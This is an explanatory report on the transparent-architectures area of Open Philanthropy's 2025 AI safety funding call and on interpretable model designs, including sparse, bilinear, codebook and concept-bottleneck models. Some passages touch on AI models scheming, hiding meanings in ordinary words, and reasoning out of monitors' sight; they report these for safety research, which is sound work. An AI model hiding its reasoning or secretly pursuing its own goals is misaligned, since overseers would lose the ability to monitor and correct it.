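# More Transparent Architectures in Open Philanthropy's 2025 Technical AI Safety Call

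## What the call asked for and what was funded

"More transparent architectures" was one of 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research that opened in February 2025. The area was for researchers who wanted to build language models that are easier to understand from the start, rather than analyze ordinary models after training. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but the call's documents still use the old name.

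### Transformers, superposition and two ways of reading a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to many thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the token's vector, so the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun it refers to. The feedforward step works on each position alone. It turns a vector x into x + W₂·f(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are large matrices of learned numbers and f is a simple nonlinear function. The entries of f(W₁x) are the layer's "neurons".

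After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and a model writes a paragraph by running one forward pass per token. When it writes out its reasoning before giving an answer, that text is called its chain of thought.

Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every number in this process, but it is hard to tell what the numbers mean. They would be easier to interpret if each neuron, or each coordinate of a vector, stood for one property of the text, such as "this text is in French". Researchers call such a property a feature. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) notes that language models instead often spread one concept over many internal dimensions, and that a single dimension can respond to several unrelated concepts.

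The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles can grow exponentially with n. If each feature gets one of these nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few features are active on any one token, the overlaps cause errors small enough to be outweighed by the extra capacity. But the network becomes harder to interpret, because each neuron carries a little of many features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) starts with a language model whose neurons mostly have one meaning each and traces how compression produces neurons with several.

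Post-hoc interpretability analyses a trained model without changing it. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal vectors as sums of a few features, drawn from a dictionary with many more features than the vectors have dimensions. Training penalises both the difference between the original and rebuilt vectors and the amount of feature activity. The method has found features for cities, people and programming patterns, according to *Mixture of Wide Experts*. However, the dictionary is an approximation, and the original network still computes in coordinates that mix features together. Open Philanthropy wrote in the call that real-world applications of interpretability had "so far been limited", with few cases in which they beat methods that ignore a model's internals.

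Interpretability by design changes the network, rather than the methods used to analyze it, by constraining the architecture or training so that the network's parts are readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, includes an example showing that dividing a model into separate parts does not necessarily make it easier to read. A mixture-of-experts model splits its feedforward step into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Developers typically train the routing to spread the work evenly, not to match experts with meanings, so an expert may not have a distinct subject.

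### The call

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It said it wanted to keep AI agents of near-human ability under human control, and to find safety techniques that would still work on systems far beyond human ability, where it expected many current methods to fail. For the second aim, it wanted a reliable way to predict what a model will do in new settings. It named making a model's internal structure more transparent as one possible way to do this, alongside more theoretical approaches.

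Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks, and to decide on full proposals about two months after receiving them. Applications closed on April 15, 2025, but the form stayed open until July 15 for people revising an earlier submission and for late applicants, who faced a higher bar. The funder later dropped a July deadline for full proposals and said it would keep considering them into August and September. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing bills, a single project of six months to two years, a new academic lab or an entire research organisation.

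The 21 areas fell into five groups. "Model transparency" was the largest, with seven areas, including "More transparent architectures". Most of the other six concern existing models: applying knowledge of internals to practical tasks, monitoring internal activity for signs of misbehaviour, finding features, and building benchmarks for interpretability methods. Two are closer to work on new architectures. One example under "Toy models for interpretability" was reverse-engineering tiny language models with a modified, more readable architecture. "Externalizing reasoning" was for training models that are very weak in a single forward pass but much stronger when they reason at length in words. Neither carried the warning that the funder attached to "More transparent architectures".

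### What a proposal had to do

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the longer guide that accompanied the call, sets out the terms for each area. Some earlier researchers had looked for architectures that were easier to interpret than the standard one and just as capable. The funder would have liked that too, but wrote that it still saw value in simpler, more transparent models that could act as proxies for opaque, more capable ones. The call's short summary explicitly says that proposals need not compete with mainstream models.

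Projects had to end in a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open model with 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Early work could use toy models, but Open Philanthropy argued that it is hard to know whether an approach makes language models more interpretable without testing it on one. The minimum was still low, since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. A design that met it might not stay readable in a model thousands of times larger.

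Proposals also had to be clear about the computing budget needed to learn whether the idea works at all, and the budget needed to learn whether it can compete with existing methods. For large projects, the funder reserved the right to add, after the first stage, its criteria for "moonshots", the category for wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Those criteria include a strong record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, and a convincing case that the central problems are tractable.

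Applicants also had to investigate whether the new model is more interpretable than existing ones, the remaining condition and the one that separates this area from ordinary architecture research. For a small change to the transformer, Open Philanthropy suggested applying an established interpretability technique to both the new model and a conventional one and comparing how well it works. The technique may not apply to a model with a very different structure. In that case, the funder suggested looking for behaviours that are easier to explain in the new model or, better, measuring success at a practical task that depends on interpretability.

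The funder warned that it is not significant progress merely to convert part of a model into natural language, a Bayes net (a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached) or a Boolean circuit (a network of and, or and not gates). "After all, matrix multiplications can be described in natural language," the funder remarked. For example, a matrix of 512 by 2,048 numbers could be written out as about a million clauses of the form "multiply the third input by 0.02 and add it to the total". Each clause would be true, but the reader would still not know what the matrix is for. Converting a network into a Boolean circuit has the same problem, because any network that runs on a digital computer is already one at the level of the chip. A description is useful if it is short or lets someone predict what the model will do, and changing the notation does not guarantee either.

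An analysis of how much harder it would be to reach frontier capability with the new approach was only a "nice-to-have". This was generous to researchers, who could propose a readable model without first showing that anyone would ever want to build a large one, but it postponed the question that largely determines the approach's practical value for safety.

These conditions reflect a trade-off that Open Philanthropy described in the call. An architecture that stays close to frontier language models is more likely to yield findings that carry over to the models people use, and more likely to become competitive. An architecture that departs further can be much more interpretable, but studying it may teach researchers little about other models. The funder said it would consider a range of points along the "Pareto frontier" of this trade-off, meaning designs that could not gain on one side without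 losing on the other, and it ruled out neither end. A design that differed greatly from current models but was only slightly more interpretable would not have been on that frontier.

In the call's summary of the area, Open Philanthropy was "especially interested" in getting models to reason in natural language, either by moving much more of the reasoning into the chain of thought or by replacing parts of the forward pass with natural-language questions. The guide instead begins with changes to the standard architecture that reduce capability only slightly, such as removing superposition, making the mathematics easier to analyse, dividing the network into readable modules or separating shallow computation from deep. Natural-language questions come later, with a note that such projects, as then envisioned, were probably too expensive to train and would interest the funder only if they overcame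 that problem. Chain-of-thought work had its own area, "Externalizing reasoning". An applicant who read only the summary might therefore have chosen the option with the biggest unsolved cost problem, or one that fitted better under a different heading.

### Why the bar was high

The funder marked its eight favourites among the call's 21 areas with a star, and marked three areas where it would "have a high bar" with a dagger. "More transparent architectures" has a dagger, the only one in its group. The other two daggers went to conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and to the moonshots. The funder advised anyone hesitating between areas to avoid those with a dagger.

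Open Philanthropy gave two reasons. It wrote that the topic is promising in the abstract but has historically had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability". It also said it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones.

These two reasons deserve different weight. The first is a judgement about the research, but the guide's entry includes no count of failed attempts to support it. Nearly the same wording appears in the guide's flag on foundational research into the nature of agency, which suggests a general wariness of attractive topics that move slowly, more than a specific finding about architectures. The second reason concerns the funder, so it isn't evidence against the research.

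Jake Mendel (2025), a member of the funder's technical safety team, wrote in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that when the team is not doing something, there is a good chance that it lacks either the capacity to think about it or "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". He was describing the team's work in general. A colleague replied that without Mendel the team's grants in interpretability and theory would have been fewer and less impactful, because the colleague knew those fields much less well. If one person's arrival could make that much difference to interpretability as a whole, the team may well have had nobody who could confidently judge a specialised area such as more transparent architectures.

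### The funding record

Open Philanthropy had funded this kind of work before the call. It recommended $100,000 to FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, for a project led by Alex Tamkin, who held an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship. The project aimed to design a new kind of network that would be easier to understand than a transformer and could be used in its place. Open Philanthropy had earlier granted FAR AI $50,000 for interpretability research with Tamkin.

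Open Philanthropy's entry for the larger grant is undated, but it refers to the earlier "December 2022 support." Longterm Wiki's *Transparent Architectures*, a page in a third-party grants database, dates the grant to March 2023, which is consistent with a later entry for FAR AI in which Open Philanthropy mentions its March 2023 support. Two years after the grant, the area guide cited work by Tamkin and colleagues as an example of the attempts to eliminate superposition that Open Philanthropy would consider funding.

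No grant from 2025 or 2026 is publicly known to fall under more transparent architectures. Longterm Wiki lists Tamkin's grant as the only one for transparent architectures from any year. That grant equals a quarter of one per cent of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on the 2025 call. No grant title in the part of Open Philanthropy's grant list that was public in November 2025 mentions interpretable or transparent architectures.

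Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of the funder's giving, lists two grants that might relate to more transparent architectures. One is $1.1 million to the research group Redwood Research for collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the 2025 call. The entry names the call but none of its 21 areas. The other is $743,500 to Stanford University for interpretability research under Christopher Potts, and its entry mentions neither the call nor new architectures. Most interpretability research deals with existing models, so counting the Stanford grant here would be a guess.

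The silence of the record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Many titles on Open Philanthropy's list describe the recipient and hardly the research: $885,000 went to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research", and $775,000 to a laboratory at Berkeley under the laboratory's name. A project on architectures could sit inside a grant like these, or inside the Redwood collaborations, without leaving a trace in any title. It could also have come in under "Toy models" or "Externalizing reasoning". After an earlier call, which closed in January 2022, the funder published a list of the successful proposals, as it noted on the page of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. No such list for the 2025 call seems to be public. (The interpretability part of that earlier call, incidentally, asked for a mechanistic understanding of neural networks and did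 not ask for new designs.)

Staff time was scarcer than money, so lack of money is unlikely to explain the gap. In a late 2025 job notice, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), Coefficient Giving put its technical safety grants at $40 million for 2024 and expected more than $130 million for 2025. The final figure was above $150 million, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page where the training programme MATS advertises fellowships with the team. Coefficient Giving had three grantmakers on the team and wrote of having to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, which puts topics that reviewers already find hard to assess at a disadvantage.

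By September 2026 the sums had grown again. Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The largest grant it named was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also named grants of more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. None of the grants it described was for building more interpretable architectures, but an update like this covers only a few large grants and would be unlikely to mention one the size of Tamkin's.

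The area may get another chance at funding, since Coefficient Giving wrote in the job notice that with more staff it might update and reopen the call from time to time, or even keep it open permanently. MATS says its fellows on the team would help shape future calls, among other tasks.

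## Sparse, bilinear and modular changes to the transformer

The first example projects in the area guide keep the transformer and change one part of it. Open Philanthropy pointed to earlier designs for most of them, starting with two attempts to eliminate superposition. The main later result, a transformer with nearly all its weights set to zero, came out in November 2025, after applications closed.

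### Softmax linear units

In 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic tried to reduce superposition by changing only the nonlinear function in the feedforward step. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on the largest numbers. Multiplying each input by its weight lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that sits on one neuron survives, since (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore has a reason to give a feature its own neuron.

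The new function made neurons much easier to read, but models that used it performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, right after the function. Models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters then matched ordinary transformers, with a gap equivalent to at most a 5% difference in model size.

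Evaluators from the team measured interpretability by looking at passages on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron passed if they could find, within a minute or two, one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The team examined 60 neurons per model, so the increase in the 64-layer model amounts to about five neurons.

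The normalisation step that restored performance also seems to have reintroduced superposition. When no single neuron is strongly active, layer normalisation scales up the faint, spread-out patterns that SoLU has shrunk. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to fall on unrelated text. The check was informal and unblinded, but its result is consistent with the recovery in performance. The team warned that anyone who looked only at the clean neurons might wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

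The team later added a note that it had become more pessimistic about its measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore poor evidence that the models were more interpretable overall. Ordinary neurons may also be more helpful than the design assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues later found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feedforward neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

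A hard limit on how many neurons can be active removes the faint patterns of activity that could otherwise be rescaled. The model in *Sparse Transformer* sets all but the K most active neurons in each feedforward layer to zero, and in the main version only 8 of 8,192 can be active on a token. The researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with equal prediction loss and 50% for guessing. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the sparse model's individual predictions.

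The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons to reach the same loss. But going from 64 active neurons to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. All of these models had five layers and were trained only on simple children's stories, so the ratio may not hold for general text.

### Codebook features

With support from an Open Philanthropy fellowship, Alex Tamkin worked on a stricter constraint. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, gave the network a learned list of vectors, called codes, at each layer. The network compares its activation vector a with every code, picks the k codes that point in the most similar directions, and passes on their sum:

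a → c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ.

The model does not pass the original vector on. Each code is either on or off, so it cannot carry extra information by being slightly active. The researchers inserted these lists into trained models and continued training, with an added penalty that kept the chosen codes close to the vectors they replaced.

They first tested the method on an artificial language in which each sequence moves at random between 100 numbered states along permitted routes. Individual codes identified the current state with 97.1% precision on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. But the model they analysed, which used one code at each location, made permitted moves only 64% of the time, against 97% for the ordinary model. Using 128 codes at each location raised this to 96%, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to interpret than a single code.

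The same problem appeared in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. Its next-token accuracy was 50.5% without codebooks and 46.7% with eight codes per attention head. Tamkin and colleagues called this loss modest, but an ordinary model less than half the size, with 160 million parameters, also scored about 46.7%.

In return, they could steer the model. Switching on the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%. Other codes were harder to interpret. One that tracked fighting in a smaller model could fire on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

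The codebooks also add computation, because each one is much wider than the network around it. Tamkin and colleagues showed that fast search methods could speed up the lookup when the model runs. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), which presents a similar design, still describes the inefficiency of wide codebook layers as an unsolved problem in the earlier work.

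### Weight-sparse transformers

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, each could still take input from thousands of others, making the network's computation hard to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited these connections by training transformers on Python code with most weights held at exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and zeroed the rest. They started with all the weights and tightened the limit over roughly the first half of training, until the sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many parts of the network.

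The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. Their method gives every node (such as a neuron or one channel of an attention head) an on-off switch, and trains the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. A switched-off node stays frozen at its average value. Circuits found this way were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary, dense models with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

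One circuit decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In the first feedforward step, one neuron becomes active on either kind of opening quote. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
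3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even here most of their connections serve other functions.

A second circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough. The average gets diluted as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The complete model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence than the circuit's size, because the prediction covered the whole model on new inputs and could have been wrong. However, the team chose the three circuits it studied because they seemed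 simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

#### Whether the circuits are real

A replication posted in February 2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but gave reasons to doubt that the circuits show what the model does. The author pruned small two-layer models for a nonsense task, in which a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods," should be followed by "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned this rule. The real version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

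Pruning also produced wrong explanations for things the model could do. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so "choose the opposite gender to the second name" worked equally well. Many pruning runs produced a circuit that followed this second rule. The full model can't have relied on that rule, because it chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender.

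The author blamed the pruning method and drew no conclusion about sparse training itself. The replication also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had used average values. The author thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would also have given larger ones, with around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. So the 16-fold figure shows that small circuits can do the tasks in sparse models, but further tests are needed to show that the models use those circuits.

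In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time instead of pruning for a task. For each weight, they recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little. To pass, a rule also had to work reliably on new text.

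| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture as the second | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison, since those models differ mainly in sparsity. This comparison supports the claim that sparse training makes the weights themselves easier to understand. But at least 85% of the surviving weights in both sparse models failed the test, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what it contributes.

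#### Cost and bridges

Gao and colleagues reported that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Hardware causes much of the problem, because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an H100, a common AI chip, the units that handle such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. The team expected better software to help somewhat, but concluded that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed both problems as open.

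To get around this, the team proposed using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate one model's activity into the other's before every attention and feedforward step. Training rewarded both accurate translation and good predictions when a computation started in one model and finished in the other.

In one experiment, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote to "single" and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model, so they show only that the method can work. The researchers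 suggested training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would require far fewer resources than explaining everything a model does.

In the forum comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one member of the team called interpretable pretraining, or building readable models from scratch, "a downside of our approach". The researcher thought it was worth accepting because the resulting circuits are so clean.

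### Bilinear layers

Sparse designs try to make the parts of a network meaningful. Bilinear layers instead make the mathematics of the feedforward step easier to analyse. The nonlinear function in an ordinary layer acts on each neuron separately, and there is no general way to multiply out the weights on either side of it. A bilinear layer drops that function and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The layer is still nonlinear, because it multiplies the input by itself, but it contains nothing more complicated than products of pairs of inputs.

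Each output is (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are the matching rows of W and V. This can also be written as xᵀMx, with M = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ). M is symmetric, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches or flips without turning. If those directions are e₁, e₂, … (each of length one) and the stretching factors, or eigenvalues, are λ₁, λ₂, …, then

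output = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term measures how strongly the input points along one direction, and the eigenvalue gives the size and sign of that direction's effect on the output.

For example, if w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². Here M has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Both w and v mix the two inputs, but the eigenvectors separate them, showing that the first input raises the output and the second lowers it. An input of (3, 1) gives 4 × 2 = 9 − 1 = 8. The same method works for any weighted sum of outputs, because their matrices can be added with the same weights.

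This analysis needs only the weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features from a sample of text. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) raises the concern that those features may depend on the sample and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues reported in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that bilinear layers perform competitively. In toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, they found that a few interpretable eigenvectors captured much of the structure in the weights.

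The eigenvectors always exist, but they may not be interpretable. *Weight-based Decomposition* found that they were easier to interpret when training included noise and a penalty on large weights, so the architecture isn't enough by itself. The method also covers only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, three produce products of eight, and the attention steps in between have to be explained separately. Bilinear layers don't prevent superposition either, so researchers still have to find which directions in a layer's input and output represent features.

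### Modules and early layers

The guide also suggested dividing a network into modules and encouraging each one to be interpretable. Among its examples were brain-inspired modular training, by Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), and work by Golechha and colleagues on training networks to split into clusters. The general idea is to add a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · P,

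where P is larger when the network is less modular, and λ sets how much prediction accuracy the developer will give up for modularity. If it works, a researcher can study one module without having to follow the whole network.

Modules can still depend on each other when the penalty is low. For instance, if P depends on the size of the weights between modules, a small weight can still carry a strong signal when it multiplies a large activation. Cutting the connections and measuring how much the predictions change is a more direct test. Even a separate module may not have a recognisable subject, as with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

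Open Philanthropy's last proposal in this group, and the only one for which the guide cites no earlier work, is a training penalty that pushes each computation into the earliest layer that can do it. Its example was a copying mechanism called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it last time. This takes two steps, so it could fit in the first two layers. If all computations that need few steps moved to the earliest possible layers, the late layers would contain only those that need many, and researchers could concentrate on them.

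Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit shows why this might help. It has only two steps, one at the very start of the network and one in layer 10. Someone looking for sophisticated reasoning in layer 10 would have to recognise and set aside a simple copying rule.

Some simple computation, however, has to happen in late layers. In their SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues found neurons near the output that spell out a word already selected by earlier layers, such as one that follows "st" with "rag" on the way to "stragglers". These neurons can't do their job until the word is selected, so even a successful penalty would leave some shallow computation in the late layers. The penalty might also crowd more features into the early layers, and so increase superposition there.

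## Models that work through named concepts or written questions

Sparse and bilinear models are easier to analyze than ordinary ones, but they still compute with vectors that someone has to interpret. Open Philanthropy's boldest example project would replace part of the network with plain-language questions.

### Written questions in place of layers

The starting point is an ordinary trained model. A developer would then:

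1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer, which gives a dictionary of features, each with its own vector.
2. Have a language model describe each feature in words.
3. Remove the layers before that point. In their place, ask a language model one question about the prompt for each feature, such as "Is this text in French?"
4. Multiply each feature's vector by the answer (say, 1 for yes and 0 for no), add up the results and feed the sum into the remaining layers.
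5. Fine-tune the remaining layers to recover some of the lost performance.

A person could check any answer by reading the prompt, or change one answer and see how that affects the prediction. This makes the questions more useful than a wordy transcript of matrix multiplications, which the funder warned would not count as progress. But the later layers would still be an ordinary network, and the language model answering the questions would be as opaque as any other. Yes-or-no answers would also lose information about how strongly each feature was active.

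The bigger problem, which Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to overcome, is the amount of computation required. Checking 10,000 features at each of 1,000 words takes 10 million queries for a single prompt. Even if each call to the language model covered 1,000 queries, the prompt would need 10,000 calls. Fine-tuning on a billion words would take 10 trillion queries.

It also suggested searching directly for questions that could replace parts of a network, without an autoencoder. This is hard because training makes many tiny adjustments to numbers, and there is no sentence a hundredth of the way from "Is this about a city?" to "Is this about a river?" One possible solution is to give the model a probability distribution over sentences, since probabilities can change gradually. This would help find good questions but wouldn't remove the work of answering them.

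### Moving reasoning into the chain of thought

The call's other natural-language route keeps the transformer but moves reasoning out of the forward pass and into written text. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take. To name the capital of the country where a painter was born, for example, a model must first identify the country. Open Philanthropy cited research in which models could do this kind of multi-step reasoning reliably only if they wrote out the intermediate steps. If a model has to write down "the painter was born in Spain", a reader can see that step. Open Philanthropy thought the same might apply to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, because scheming may also take several steps.

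Proposals in the separate area "Externalizing reasoning" had to widen the gap between a model's performance with and without a chain of thought more than existing techniques do. They also had to go beyond what companies already have commercial reasons to do, and the reasoning had to be in natural language. Elsewhere in the guide, Open Philanthropy noted that models might still use ordinary words to encode hidden meanings.

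In one example project, a frontier model would insert written reasoning before every hard-to-predict word in a training set, until each word followed easily from the text before it. An extremely small model trained on the result might learn to reason in writing, even if it could not otherwise write coherent text. A narrower project would filter the training data so that a model could not reason about scheming without writing that reasoning down.

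Mainstream models seem to be moving in the opposite direction. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, keeping the forward pass weak may mean giving up some of the benefits of better pretraining.

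### Sense vectors and concept bottlenecks

Other designs leave the reasoning inside the network but make the last step before the prediction readable. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues gave each word several fixed "sense vectors". The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text. One vector for "bank" might make words about money more likely, and another words about rivers. Because the vectors are fixed, a researcher can work out once which words each one makes more likely, and the result holds in every context. But a transformer still computes the weights, so it is no easier to find out why the model gave one sense more weight than another.

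In a concept bottleneck, the developer chooses the named concepts in advance, whereas sense vectors have no names until someone interprets them. A bird classifier, for example, might score a photo for "red wings" and "hooked beak" and then predict the species from those scores alone. This approach is harder to apply to language, because no list of concepts covers everything that helps to predict the next word. Later versions therefore add a second channel for information that the named concepts miss.

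### How Steerling-8B works

The largest language model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026 and announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026). It has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers, mathematics and code. As a diffusion model, it fills in blanked-out tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. The concept bottleneck also works with ordinary next-word models.

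The technical report by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the design. After the last of the transformer's 32 layers, a "concept module" splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- **k** is the sum of the vectors for 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1.
- **u** is the same kind of sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names.
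- **ε** is whatever is left over.

The model's score for a possible next word y is the dot product of h with that word's output vector w. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

score(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w,

and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Suppose that "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the output vector for "olive" is 2.5. The concept then adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the score for "olive". The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, so the full list has at most 160 entries plus the leftover.

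The three parts add up exactly to h because ε is defined as the difference between h and the other two, so the sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. Whether the model uses the concepts depends on training.

Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts and a huge amount of labelled text. It had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. The team clustered the tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates to get the 33,732 concepts. It then trained a much smaller model to label the rest of the training text. This method is similar to the question-answering layer but takes less computation, because Guide Labs ran the language model only while preparing the data, not for every prompt. The disadvantage is that an ordinary transformer computes the activations. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim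 that the whole model is understandable.

The labels apply to whole passages, typically of about 150 tokens, and don't show which token expresses a concept. Training therefore rewards the model if a concept is active somewhere in the passage. If its activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the model's probability that the concept is present is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 92%. Another penalty discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating what the named ones represent. The team also randomly blanked out some of the leftover during training to keep the model from relying on it too much.

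### Whether the cost stays fixed

In an earlier post, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described interpretability as a "fixed tax", a small constant overhead that does not grow with the model. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training next-word and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the concept module. They fitted curves of the form

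loss ≈ a · Cᵇ,

where C is the amount of training computation and b is negative. If the concept module moved b closer to zero, the models with concepts would fall further behind as computation increased.

| Exponent | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, next-word models | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Loss, diffusion models | −0.053 | −0.072 |
| Best model size, next-word models | 0.528 | 0.621 |
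| Best model size, diffusion models | 0.632 | 0.686 |

Adding concepts moved the loss exponents further from zero. For next-word models, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. The other exponents, which describe how quickly the best model size grows with computation, also rose. Models with concepts therefore do best with somewhat more parameters and less text, which is not a drawback in itself.

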